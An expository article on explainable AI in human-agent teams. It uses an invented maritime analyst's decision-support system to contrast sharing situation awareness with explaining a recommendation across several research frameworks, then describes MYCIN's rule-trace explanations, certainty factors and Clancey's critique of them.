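# Explainable AI in human-agent teams: how an artificial teammate discloses its reasoning, and how that differs from sharing situation awareness

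## The analyst, the recommendation and the terms needed

Explainable AI (XAI) is the study of methods that let an artificial system give the reasons for its outputs in a form people can understand. In a human-agent team, at least one person and one artificial agent work towards a common goal and depend on each other's work. The agent can keep its partner up to date on the state of the world, the task and its own workings, which researchers discuss as situation awareness. It can also give its reasons for a recommendation or an action, which is the subject of XAI. People easily confuse the two because both kinds of information tend to appear on the same screen.

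In an invented case, a maritime analyst at a coastguard centre uses a decision-support system that tracks shipping. At two in the morning, her screen shows a ship 12 nautical miles from a seabed cable, moving towards it at 2 knots. At that speed, the ship should reach the cable in six hours. Its transponder, the radio device that broadcasts a ship's identity and position, is silent. Below this report, the system recommends sending a patrol aircraft.

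The report shares situation awareness, but every item in it could be true and the analyst could still wonder why she should send the aircraft. Slow ships cross cables without harming them, transponders break, and she could hail the ship by radio or send a boat. An explanation answers her question by showing how the system got from the report to the recommendation. Perhaps a silent transponder and a slow approach together resemble earlier cases in which an anchor damaged a cable, and no patrol boat can get there within six hours.

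### Whether the two are a team

In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a Delft University of Technology dissertation, Verhagen (2026) defines a human-agent team as at least one human and one AI agent collaborating towards a common goal. The agent can be anything from a virtual decision-support system to a physical robot, so the analyst and her system count as a team.

Not everyone would count decision-support systems as teammates. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, associate these systems with helping individuals at their own tasks. They see machines that act as an equal member or support the team as a whole as central to human-autonomy teams. In their example, a pilot treats a sophisticated autopilot as part of the plane's controls, but would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone instead of a trusted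 wingman. The analyst's system falls somewhere between the two, since it controls nothing but offers a judgement about what she should do next. She needs the reason for that judgement whether or not the system counts as a teammate.

Interdependence, the degree to which teammates need each other's actions or information to do their own part, matters more. Verhagen distinguishes required interdependence, where one party lacks the knowledge, skills or resources to do the job alone, from opportunistic interdependence, where working together is optional but more effective. The analyst cannot follow every ship on the coast, and the system has no authority over aircraft, so their interdependence is required on both sides. If she only used the system to look up a ship's past voyages faster than she could herself, their interdependence would be opportunistic, and she could more easily catch a wrong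 answer.

What does such a team need in order to work? van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), most of them at the Dutch research organisation TNO, start from these requirements:

- **Common ground.** Team members share beliefs about the state of the world, the goals and the conventions of the task. The analyst and the system must mean the same cable by "the cable".
- **Interpredictability.** Each can predict the other's actions with reasonable accuracy. The analyst expects an alert whenever a silent ship nears a cable, and so can read something into the absence of one.
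- **Directability.** Each can redirect the other's behaviour. She can have the system leave out a known survey vessel, or look for an option cheaper than an aircraft.

The same list appears earlier in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), which draws on relay races, drivers in traffic and the coaching of school football teams. Klein and colleagues treat common ground as a process in which people keep testing, updating and repairing what they take each other to understand, and never get it perfect. They also think common ground may be the most important basis for predicting a partner, so the requirements depend on one another.

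Van Diggelen and colleagues list shared situation awareness and explanations as separate functions under common ground. Sharing situation awareness covers the current state of the task environment, the team's activities and its progress. It includes deciding what to leave out, because a partner who receives everything soon has too much to read. Explanations are for when one member doesn't understand another's action or utterance and needs to know the meaning, motive or assumption behind it. In Klein and colleagues' terms, an explanation repairs common ground that has already broken down.

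To explain an output, the system has to trace its own reasoning, inference, classification or input-output mapping, depending on the technology. A trace is a record or reconstruction of the steps or inputs that produced the output. Because explaining requires this, van Diggelen and colleagues regard it as typically a more advanced function than sharing situation awareness. The system needs no trace to display the ship's speed, but it needs one to explain its output about the aircraft truthfully.

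### Situation awareness, alone and in company

The standard account of situation awareness comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who defined it in 1988. In *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, a report for the US Air Force, Endsley and Jones (1997) explained its three levels using examples of pilots and enemy aircraft, but the ship example works equally well.

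| Level | What the person does | The analyst and the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Notices the relevant elements and their state | Sees the ship's position, its speed and the silent transponder |
| 2. Comprehension | Puts the elements together and grasps what they mean for her goals | Recognises a possible threat to a cable she has to protect |
| 3. Projection | Anticipates what will happen next | Expects the ship over the cable in six hours |

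A novice may match an experienced colleague at perception but fall far short at comprehension, and a well-designed display can make up some of the difference. Endsley and Jones point out that aircrew have little use for their latitude and longitude. They need their position relative to a base or a target, which is level 2 information, and a computer can also work out the time to the next point, which is level 3. The analyst's report is good by that standard. "12 nautical miles from the cable" gives the ship's position relative to what she cares about, and "six hours" is a projection, though it holds only while the ship keeps its course and speed (at 6 knots it would arrive in two hours). The report covers all three levels but gives no reason for sending an aircraft.

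The team also includes the crew of the patrol aircraft, who need to know the weather over the search area. The analyst needs to know who operates the cable, and they all need the ship's position. Team situation awareness is the degree to which every member has the awareness that his or her own job requires. Shared situation awareness covers only what more than one member needs to know, and is the degree to which those members have the same awareness of it. If the crew has no weather report, team awareness suffers but shared awareness does not, because the analyst does not need to know the weather. If the crew is using the ship's midnight position and the analyst is using the latest one, both kinds of awareness suffer.

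However, agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Two teammates who share the same picture of a situation may both be right or both be wrong. If their pictures differ, one may be right, or both may be wrong in different ways. Endsley and Jones consider a shared but wrong picture the most dangerous case, because nothing seems wrong to either teammate. Their example is a fighter crew who keep trusting their flight path until an alarm warns them of a mountain they did not expect.

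Suppose the cable's operator re-laid a section last year, but the analyst's chart and the system's database both still show the old route. She and the system agree on a distance of 12 nautical miles, but their agreement doesn't confirm it because both figures rely on the same outdated route. An explanation that named the database and its date would at least let her question whether the route was current.

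Endsley and Jones held that situation awareness exists only in the human mind, but *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022), a chapter by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, extends the idea to AI systems. The committee says these systems will need working models of the world, of themselves and of their teammates. It uses "self-awareness" to mean only that an AI system tracks its own performance and capabilities, without implying consciousness. It also expects frequent mismatches between human and AI situation awareness, because people and machines take in information through different sensors and probably interpret it differently.

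The committee notes that some writers use "common ground" to mean shared situation awareness. The wider sense in van Diggelen and colleagues, which also includes goals and conventions, is more useful here because it can include explanations.

### Words for explanations and their effects

A **mental model** is a person's lasting set of beliefs about how a system works. After a year of night shifts, the analyst may believe that her system is good at spotting silent ships and poor at telling trawlers from tugs. She keeps that belief after tonight's ship has gone, whereas her awareness of the ship changes by the minute. The National Academies committee likewise describes constantly updated awareness as sitting within more static and general mental models.

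Mental models also direct attention and fill in missing data. Endsley and Jones connect them with pilot losses in the Vietnam air war. Most of the pilots lost were lost in their first ten missions, before they had built the models needed to read combat quickly. The loss figures alone don't prove that missing mental models were the cause, since new pilots lacked other things too, but the idea also applies to an analyst in her first week with an unfamiliar system.

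A **local explanation** covers one output, such as why the system picked this ship and why it recommended an aircraft tonight. A **global explanation** describes how the system behaves in general, including which features of a ship usually lead to a recommendation and which hardly count. It informs the analyst's mental model directly. She can also build that model from local explanations, but this is slow because she learns case by case, and she may generalise wrongly from a handful of odd ships.

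Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some come directly from the steps the system took, as when a program prints the rule it applied. A **post-hoc explanation** comes from a separate method that runs after the output exists. For example, the method might change the ship's record to show the transponder on, rerun the system, and report that the recommendation disappears. The explanation is post-hoc because of how it is produced, regardless of when the analyst reads it.

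An explanation is **faithful** if it describes what actually produced the output, and merely **plausible** if it only sounds right. For example, the system might recommend an aircraft chiefly because one is idle at a nearby airfield, while its on-screen explanation cites the ship's silent transponder. The analyst already distrusts silent ships, so she would accept the explanation and form a false belief about how the system works. The next time it recommended an idle aircraft, she would mistake this for good judgement about transponders. She could not detect the error from the wording, because faithful and merely plausible explanations can read exactly alike.

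**Appropriate reliance** means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. Suppose eight of the system's ten recommendations are sound. An analyst who approves all ten is right eight times without exercising any judgement, while one who rejects only the two bad ones shows appropriate reliance. Counting how often people follow advice is therefore of little use without knowing when the advice was good.

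Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior. Verhagen calls trust appropriate when it matches the agent's actual trustworthiness. Explanations can raise trust above that level. According to the National Academies' *AI Transparency and Explainability* (2022), a companion chapter by the same committee, explanations have increased trust in automated systems even when they gave the receiver no meaningful new information, at the risk of over-reliance.

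### What the analyst needs a reason for

The analyst's use of an explanation depends first on how much time she has. The National Academies committee observes that people cannot absorb extensive explanations when their workload is high. It expects explanations to be useful when there is time before a decision, or in a review afterwards. During fast work, people depend more on **display transparency**, the real-time information on what the system is doing. The analyst has six hours, which is enough time to read an explanation. If the ship had been one nautical mile from the cable, the analyst would have had half an hour, and she might sensibly have sent the aircraft based on the report and read the reasons in the morning.

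The analyst has time to compare the system's reason with what she knows. If the reason fits, she can accept the recommendation on that basis rather than out of habit. She can also reject it. Suppose the system recommends sending a patrol aircraft largely because a vessel's transponder is silent, but she knows that the owner reported it broken yesterday. The recommendation then loses its main support, which she could not have recognized if the system had given only the recommendation.

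Often she can't do either, and then she can use the reason to decide what to check. She can look up the records of past incidents if the reason includes earlier anchor damage, or the duty roster if it includes patrol boats, and may find that one put to sea an hour ago. The committee compares asking for an explanation in order to check someone's reasoning to a teacher questioning a student.

She may also have to pass the recommendation to the duty officer who controls the aircraft, and that officer will ask her the reason for it. Van Diggelen and colleagues link human control over such systems to responsibility and accountability for the consequences of their use. Verhagen argues that explanations should make people more aware of their responsibility, rather than shift accountability to the agent. If the analyst can only reply that the system recommended it, she remains responsible for a recommendation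 she can't explain.

These uses require different things from an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful reason will persuade the duty officer as well as a faithful one, and may persuade her better if it is neater. When she is checking the recommendation, however, such a reason can be worse than none, because it leads her to look up the transponder when she should have questioned the idle aircraft.

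## Where sharing situation awareness ends and explaining begins

In the ship example, it is easy to tell the report from the reason for sending an aircraft. Researchers nevertheless disagree about what separates the two, and some place one inside the other. Four messages that could appear on the analyst's screen help to compare their views:

- **Position:** "Ship 12 nautical miles from the cable, transponder silent."
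- **Recommendation:** "Send a patrol aircraft."
- **Reason:** "Aircraft recommended because a silent transponder and a slow approach resemble earlier cases of anchor damage."
- **What-if:** "If the transponder came back on, the system would withdraw the recommendation."

### What the system has to trace

Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish explaining from sharing situation awareness by what the system needs internally, since only explaining requires a record of how the system reached an output. The best argument for this distinction is that engineers can use it to work out what they have to build.

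SAIL is a software layer that developers can add to an existing autonomous system so that it can work with people. People and machines exchange messages in a common language. Each message has a label for its purpose, such as informing, asking or proposing, and uses a shared vocabulary with terms like "goal", "plan" and "action". People find these terms natural, but a drone's control program may contain nothing that corresponds to them. A **semantic anchor** provides the translation by linking a term to something in the program.

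Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that keeps turning left, turning right and moving straight on. To let a person forbid left turns, the developer changes the program so that the vehicle turns left only when a certain variable is true, and writes an anchor that sets this variable to false when the prohibition arrives. Another vehicle may instead choose its path from a map that scores each position by how desirable it is, so its anchor must lower the scores of the positions on the vehicle's left. The person sends both vehicles the same message, but each needs its own anchor to translate it.

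Anchors can also translate from the program to the person. Suppose the analyst's system has a rule that any silent ship approaching a cable at under 3 knots is a threat. A developer can tie "silent", "approaching" and "threat" to variables in the program and have the system record which rule it applied. The system could then give a truthful reason for calling a ship a threat.

A neural network makes this much harder. It represents each thing by a pattern of activity spread over many elements, whereas the message language is designed for one element per thing. In 2019, van Diggelen and colleagues called translating between these representations an open question. A developer can still label the network's output "threat" and show it to the analyst, but she would learn only what the system had concluded, not how it reached that conclusion.

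Sharing awareness and explaining both rely on anchors, but an explanation also needs a record of how one item led to another. In the prototype that van Diggelen and colleagues built, simulated drones watch the surroundings of a military base and report suspicious contacts to its commander. These reports pass through an anchor and contain the results of inference, since a drone must classify an object before it can report a threat. The prototype shared awareness but had no explanation function, so it could not show how much harder explaining would have been.

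Van Diggelen and colleagues describe explaining as "typically" more advanced than sharing situation awareness, which leaves room for exceptions. Printing the rule a program applied may take a few lines of code, while working out which of a hundred ships the analyst needs to know about requires some model of her task.

### When the information arrives

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the full report that contains the committee's two chapters, separates the two functions mainly by time. Display transparency supports situation awareness in the moment, while explainability provides the logic, process, factors or reasoning behind an action or recommendation in retrospect. This improves the person's mental model, which in turn improves later situation awareness. In fast operations, the committee expects explanations to help mostly in this indirect way.

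This division suits how long each kind of information stays useful. At the end of her shift, the analyst can still use an explanation to improve her mental model, but she no longer needs to know where a ship was at two o'clock.

The committee says that explanations generally follow a decision or action. But a system may explain before anyone asks if it anticipates that its partner will want to know its rationale and will not understand it. It can present that explanation with the decision or even before it. The committee says the explanation still comes after the system has made the decision, even if the system has not yet presented it. The committee also expects people to use explanations of a recommended course of action before they decide whether to take it.

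A decision-support system normally makes its recommendation before the analyst makes her decision. Its reason for recommending the aircraft explains an inference it has already made, but she receives that reason while she can still act on it. A designer can therefore use timing to judge when she is likely to have the attention for an explanation, but not to determine whether a message is an explanation.

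The committee's own evidence also mixes display transparency with explainability. To support display transparency, the committee cites an experiment in which an agent that advised on missions added its reasoning to the live display. Under the committee's definitions, reasoning belongs to explainability, but the participants could see it while they worked.

### Reasons as a part of awareness

If a live display can include reasons, they might simply be part of what a person needs to be aware of. That is how they appear in the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Chen and colleagues (2018) set out and extend the model in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*. It takes Endsley's three levels and lists what an agent should convey about itself to support each of them:

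1. Its current state, goals, intentions and plans.
2. Its reasoning, including the constraints and opportunities it considers when planning.
3. Its projections, including predicted consequences, the likelihood of success and any uncertainty.

The reason for the aircraft belongs at level 2, because a person comprehends what an agent is doing by knowing why. Unlike Endsley's levels, which build on one another, the SAT levels are independent kinds of information, each of which a designer can display or leave out.

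The best argument for this scheme is that an agent's reasons change during the work. Chen and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that can travel to a tree or to a sign. If it chooses the tree, it considers the constraints on getting there. If it then meets an obstruction, its projected outcome changes, and if it fails to reach the expected outcome, it plans again with new reasons. The analyst could see the same thing happen. At two o'clock the system recommends an aircraft because no boat can arrive in time. At three a boat puts to sea, but fog has closed in around the harbour, and the system still recommends the aircraft, though for a different reason.

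Reasons given in real time also let the person correct the agent. Chen and colleagues describe an agent whose plan takes three constraints into account, and an operator who knows from an intelligence report that one of them doesn't matter. The operator can tell the agent to ignore it. Without the agent's "explanation of its reasoning process", the operator might never notice that the plan was worse than it needed to be. Chen and colleagues use the word "explanation" here for something they have already included in situation awareness.

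Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, start from explanation instead. They count any information that helps a person understand an AI system's inputs, workings and outputs as an explanation, and sort explanations by Endsley's levels. Explanations for perception cover what the system did, is doing or decided. Explanations for comprehension cover why it did so and what that means for its goals. Explanations for projection cover what it will do next, what it would do in a similar case and what would have to change for it to do something else.

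Their levels differ in places from those of the SAT model. The agent's goals move from level 1 to level 2, since a goal can explain an action, and level 3 adds counterfactual cases. The what-if message about the transponder is one such case, simulating forward from a changed input to the result. The analyst could also reason backward by asking what would have to be different for the system to recommend a boat.

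Sanneman and Shah begin with what a person needs to know, and the main advantage of their scheme is that it includes a test of whether the person knows it. Researchers first work out what information each person needs to make decisions. They then run a simulated task, freeze it at random moments and ask questions at all three levels. Endsley devised this test for situation awareness in general, and Sanneman and Shah propose a version about the AI system's behaviour. In their example, an engineer and a scientist monitor a planetary rover for different purposes. The engineer might be asked how much battery charge the rover has, how much power it needs to reach the next location, and whether the charge is enough for the trip and the scientific task there.

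None of these sensible questions is about why the rover did anything, and most people would call the answers situation awareness. Sanneman and Shah's broad definition of explanation ensures that a designer doesn't overlook what the person needs, but it leaves no separate word for what the analyst wants when she asks "Why an aircraft?"

### Stating a fact and saying what depends on it

Verhagen separates the two functions again. One chapter of the dissertation reprints a 2021 paper, written with Mark Neerincx and Myrthe Tielman in response to confusion in the XAI literature. Researchers had defined "explainability", "interpretability", "transparency" and "understandability" in overlapping ways, and often in terms of one another.

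Verhagen defines transparency as disclosing elements of a system. These can be goals, beliefs, decisions and actions, or facts about its design, such as its intended users. Explainability means clarifying what the system has disclosed, by giving causal information and relating one element to another. Disclosure answers "what" questions, and clarification answers "how" and "why" questions.

Messages from a search-and-rescue robot show the difference. "The kitchen is empty" discloses a perception, and adding that the robot has just searched the kitchen clarifies it. Similarly, the robot can disclose its goal of saving all children first, and clarify it by adding that they are the most vulnerable. A teammate who hears only the goal has to guess the reason, and might conclude that the robot believes there are many children in the area and few adults. Verhagen calls a system *interpretable* if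 people can draw their own conclusions from what it discloses, and *understandable* if it also tells them how the disclosed information is connected.

These definitions are useful to experimenters because they separate what a robot discloses or clarifies, which a designer can decide, from what its teammate makes of it, which can only be measured. This separation later let Verhagen vary the messages sent by simulated robots and measure the effects of those messages in an experiment.

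Verhagen also compares this scheme with Sanneman and Shah's. Their explanations for perception count as disclosure, and their explanations for comprehension count as clarification. Explanations for projection can be either, depending on whether the system only discloses its next action or also clarifies it.

The two schemes conflict more seriously over explanations that cite an agent's beliefs. Sanneman and Shah place these at level 1, with other information about inputs. Verhagen treats "search the kitchen because there are two trapped children" as clarification because it connects a perception with a decision. Verhagen's treatment fits the ship example better. The analyst can already see that the transponder is silent, but she can't see that the silence affected the recommendation until the agent says "because the transponder is silent."

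### Four messages under five schemes

None of these researchers discussed a ship and a cable, so the table applies their definitions to a new case.

| Scheme | Position | Recommendation | Reason | What-if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Diggelen and colleagues | Shared awareness | Shared awareness | Explanation | Explanation |
| National Academies | Display transparency | Display transparency | Explanation | Unclear |
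| Chen and colleagues | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Closest to level 3 |
| Sanneman and Shah | Level 1 explanation | Level 1 explanation | Level 2 explanation | Level 3 explanation |
| Verhagen | Disclosure | Disclosure | Clarification | Clarification |

A few of these placements are debatable. In Sanneman and Shah's framework, the ship's position counts as an explanation only if the system used it as an input. Otherwise it belongs to the analyst's wider awareness of the situation, which the framework does not cover. For van Diggelen and colleagues, the recommendation is mainly what needs explaining, though it also informs the analyst about the team's activities. The what-if message is hard to classify using the National Academies committee's descriptions because it concerns the system's logic, as an explanation does, but is about the future, while the committee describes explanations as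 being about the past.

Even so, every scheme puts the position and the reason in different cells. The disagreement is over what makes them different:

- **Origin in the system.** Van Diggelen and colleagues ask whether the system has to trace its own inference to produce the message.
- **Timing.** The committee asks whether the message describes what is happening now or looks back on a decision. It adds a difference in effect, since live information supports situation awareness and explanations improve mental models.
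- **Content.** Chen and colleagues ask which aspect of the agent the message describes. Verhagen asks whether it merely states something or also connects it to something else.
- **Effect on the person.** Sanneman and Shah ask whether the message helps her to perceive, comprehend or predict the system's behaviour.

These accounts differ partly in vocabulary. Chen and colleagues could agree with Verhagen on everything the analyst's display should show and still disagree on whether to call the reason "transparency". But a designer who follows the committee might save the reason for a quiet moment, while one who follows Chen and colleagues would keep it on the screen and update it.

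The question of origin also affects how researchers test understanding. Suppose they freeze the analyst's screen and ask her why the system recommended an aircraft. She may have learned a false reason from the display, so to mark her answer they need a trace of what the system did.

### Whether either can exist without the other

A system can share situation awareness without explaining anything. The ship's position is useful to the analyst even if no one can say how the system will use it. A neural network can classify the ship as a threat, and the display can show that result without showing how the network reached it.

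How much an explanation involves situation awareness depends on what it covers. In a training session, the analyst might learn that the system gives great weight to silent transponders. She can understand this global explanation with no ship in sight. A local explanation also describes the current situation. For example, the system might tell her that it recommends an aircraft because the transponder is silent and no boat can arrive in time. If she had overlooked either fact, the explanation would improve her awareness of the situation as well as her understanding of the system.

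By Verhagen's definition, a system can clarify only what it has disclosed. In the SAT model, a designer could in principle show level 2 without level 1, but the analyst would then see reasons for a plan the system hadn't stated.

The same statement can also either share situation awareness or explain a decision, depending on the context. Chen and colleagues describe RoboLeader, an agent that helps a person guide a convoy of robotic vehicles. When it recommends a change of route, it can add "Dense fog ahead" as the reason. In a weather report, the same words would share situation awareness. In a similar example from van Diggelen and colleagues, a commander orders a drone back to the command post and the drone replies that its battery is too low. This explains why the drone is not coming back, whereas the charge level on a status panel would be situation awareness.

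In both cases, the context adds a claim that one thing depends on another. The commander can check the charge by reading a gauge, but a low reading doesn't prove that the battery is keeping the drone from returning. Likewise, the analyst can see on her receiver that the transponder is silent, but to confirm that the silence led to the recommendation, she needs to know whether the system would still recommend an aircraft if the transponder were on. It might, if the idle aircraft was the real cause. The explanation would then be unfaithful, even though every fact in it was true.

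The most useful distinction for the analyst is between a message that states how things are, which shares situation awareness, and one that claims an output depended on something, which explains. Verhagen's definition captures that second kind of claim, and van Diggelen and colleagues identify what the system needs to make it truthfully. Neither point depends on when the analyst reads the message.

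The distinction also helps classify statements of confidence, which are easy to misclassify because they concern the system itself. The committee treats confidence as part of situation awareness, and lists uncertainty about the data, what the data mean, what will happen next and whether a course of action will succeed. A system that reports "Threat, 70 per cent confidence" is giving the analyst its present assessment. The statement becomes an explanation if the system adds that its confidence is low because the last radar contact is forty minutes old.

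### Whether people can use live information under load

The committee reports a dispute over how much a person can take in while working. On one side, it cites Endsley and a 2015 US Air Force report for the view that systems that learn will increase the need for real-time display transparency. As these systems change, people's mental models become outdated or insufficient, so people can no longer predict what a system will do from what they learned in training and need to see what it is doing now.

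The committee also cites an opposing view from Miller (2021) that people in demanding military environments will be too overloaded to review and evaluate an AI system while they work. On this view, they need the information beforehand, in training, planning and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings and after-action reviews.

Both sides have a point. Suppose an overnight update makes the analyst's system give less weight to silent transponders. Her training is now misleading, and a debriefing at the end of the shift comes too late for tonight's ship. But if four ships approach four cables at once, she won't read four accounts of how the system weighs its evidence. A short notice at the start of the shift would serve her better than the debriefing or the accounts, provided the system doesn't change again during the night. The committee wants research into ways to convey such changes quickly,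 since operators may get little notice of remote updates.

The evidence on workload is inconclusive. The committee cites one study in which information about uncertainty increased workload, and several in which greater transparency did not change perceived workload. But perceived workload may stay the same because people ignore the extra information.

Sanneman and Shah note that transparency can raise or lower workload. It gives people more to read, but it can also save them calculations, as the "six hours" on the analyst's screen does. They also distinguish how much information a message contains from how many messages arrive over a period. Even short explanations can overwhelm the analyst if one arrives every minute.

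Some designs try to adjust to the person's circumstances. Verhagen suggests that a search-and-rescue drone could disclose information without explaining it when workload or time pressure is high, and explain when the pressure is low or its partner has an imprecise mental model. These conditions can conflict. For example, a new analyst with four ships on her screen has little time and an imprecise mental model, and it's unclear from the suggestion which should count for more.

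In the prototype by van Diggelen and colleagues, one module rates how relevant each event is to the commander, and another estimates how busy the commander is and what they already know. A third decides whether to pass the event on, and whether to use text or speech. The screens stay almost empty until something needs attention. A similar mechanism could limit explanations, although the prototype used it only for reports.

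The artificial teammate could also explain only on request, though the committee leaves open whether that is better than showing information continuously or in sequence. The analyst could then ask for reasons only on nights when she had time to read them. But she would have to suspect that something was wrong before she asked, and the recommendation alone might not make her suspicious.

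## MYCIN: an adviser that reads back its rules

Physicians and computer scientists at Stanford University began work on MYCIN in 1972 to advise doctors on meningitis and blood infections. The program asked a doctor about a patient, worked out which bacteria were probably responsible and recommended drugs. It gave its reasons only on request. Whenever it asked a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN is one of the clearest examples of tracing an inference, because it reasoned with rules supplied by experts and could print those rules in English.

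### Working backwards from a goal

Each MYCIN rule has a premise of one or more clauses and a conclusion with a number for its strength. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives the example that if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*.

MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, which means starting from the question to be settled and working back to the facts:

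1. The program takes a goal, such as finding the identity of an organism.
2. It looks up every rule that draws a conclusion about that goal and tries them one after another.
3. If a premise mentions something the program doesn't yet know, finding it out becomes a subgoal, and the program returns to step 1 with that subgoal.
4. If the doctor can supply the fact directly, as with a laboratory result, the program asks for it.
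5. If the premise holds, the program adds the rule's conclusion to what it knows. If a clause fails, it drops the rule.

As the program runs, it builds a trace called a "history tree", with an entry for each goal. Each entry lists the rules the program tried, whether each one succeeded and, if not, which clause failed.

### Climbing with WHY, descending with HOW

The tree connects each question to the rule that needed the answer, and that rule to the goal it served. The WHY command moves up one connection, and HOW moves down.

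In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, lists three facts it has already established, and prints the rest of Rule 37: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the organism probably belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN shows the next goal, which is to use the category in Rule 3 to identify the organism.

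The doctor then moves down the chain of reasoning and asks HOW the program established one of the three facts, that the organism can grow with or without oxygen. MYCIN cites Rule 27. When the doctor asks the same about the staining result, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

Because the tree also records failures, MYCIN could explain why it had not reached a conclusion. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it replied that it could have identified streptococcus only through Rule 33, which required a round organism, and that this organism was definitely rod-shaped.

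These answers are faithful because MYCIN prints the rule it ran, translated piece by piece from a library of 60 building blocks. Its answers about how it decides which rules to try are less secure. For these, Scott and colleagues relied on separate routines, one for each type of question, in which programmers had written what they knew about the relevant code. The program did not read that code itself, so some answers could have become false if someone had changed the code without updating the routines. The original program also gave no reasons for its choice of drugs. Clancey's *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* describes how he later filled this gap.

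### A trace with numbers

Suppose the analyst's system worked like MYCIN and had three rules:

- **Rule 1.** If a ship is approaching a cable slowly and is hiding its identity, there is evidence (0.7) that it is a threat.
- **Rule 2.** If a ship's transponder is silent and it has not answered a radio call, there is evidence (0.8) that it is hiding its identity.
- **Rule 3.** If a ship has recently stopped over another cable, there is evidence (0.4) that it is a threat.

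The system's goal is to decide whether the ship is a threat. It tries Rule 1 and finds the slow approach in its data, but the data doesn't show whether the ship is hiding its identity. Finding this out becomes a subgoal, which leads to Rule 2. The transponder is silent, so the system asks the analyst whether the ship has answered a radio call.

If she types WHY, the program prints: "This will help determine whether the ship is hiding its identity. The transponder is silent. Therefore, if the ship has not answered a radio call, there is evidence (0.8) that it is hiding its identity [Rule 2]." If she types WHY again, it prints: "In order to determine whether the ship is a threat. The ship is approaching a cable slowly. Therefore, if it is hiding its identity, there is evidence (0.7) that it is a threat [Rule 1]."

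She answers that the ship has not replied. A rule's **certainty factor** is the strength of belief in its conclusion if its premise is certain. Rule 2 has a factor of 0.8 and both its clauses are certain, so the system assigns a certainty of 0.8 to the conclusion that the ship is hiding its identity. Rule 1 has a factor of 0.7, but its premise is only 0.8 certain, so it supports the conclusion of a threat at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

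The ship's voyage record shows a stop over another cable, so Rule 3 supports the same conclusion at 0.4. The system doesn't simply add this to 0.56. Rule 3 closes 40 per cent of the gap that remains between 0.56 and certainty:

0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.736

Further support raises the total but can never take it past 1, and the order of the rules makes no difference.

If the analyst now asks HOW the system concluded that the ship is a threat, it displays that Rule 1 gave a cumulative certainty of 0.56 and Rule 3 raised it to 0.736. If she asks HOW it concluded that the ship is hiding its identity, it lists Rule 2, with a certainty of 0.8. If she asks HOW about the radio call, it displays "You said so," because she supplied that fact.

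She could check every step and still read too much into 0.736, because it looks like a probability. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* recounts how MYCIN's designers tried to treat such numbers as probabilities and gradually gave up. In one consultation, MYCIN listed eight possible identities for a single organism, led by *E. coli* at 0.74 and bacteroides at 0.7. The eight numbers add up to 2.51, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive identities can't add up to more than 1. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) shows that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe recommend a similar method based on probability theory.

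### What the rules left out

William Clancey found a more serious problem when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he reports his surprise at how little the explanations could help a student. They consisted entirely of rules and goals, and the rules left out both their medical justification and the strategy behind their order.

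One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The rule didn't include the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor needs to know this reason to judge when to break the rule, such as when an infection might kill the child and stained teeth matter less.

A better trace would not have recovered this reason, because the program never used it. The experts may not have used it either. When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they consciously took. Justifying a rule means explaining why it is sound, which is different from explaining what produced a particular output.

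Deciding how far a justification should go is also hard. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could go down to the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone. Clancey's solution was to stop at something the listener already understands, and most people are satisfied to learn that the drug stains teeth. He wrote a program that justified MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis in this way, by relating each to the usual course of an infection. For a rule about alcoholism, it explained that drinking lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and lowers the body's defences.

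The missing strategy is easier to overlook. One rule applies if the patient has meningitis, there is only circumstantial evidence about the organism, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17 and the patient is an alcoholic. MYCIN checked these clauses in sequence, so their order, which doesn't matter logically, made it consider meningitis in general before bacterial meningitis. The rule's author included the age clause on the assumption that children are not alcoholics. WHY could show these clauses, but not what they were for.

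MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so the order of its questions sometimes reflected no diagnostic strategy. If it asked about alcohol before steroids, the faithful explanation was that the alcohol rule had a lower number. A student trying to learn diagnosis could easily have invented a medical reason instead.

Clancey found that the certainty factors in causal rules also hid reasons, because they combined how strongly the evidence pointed to a disease with how important it was to consider that disease when choosing treatment. If the 0.7 in the analyst's Rule 1 worked the same way, she couldn't tell whether it meant that such ships were usually threats or that missing one would be very dangerous.

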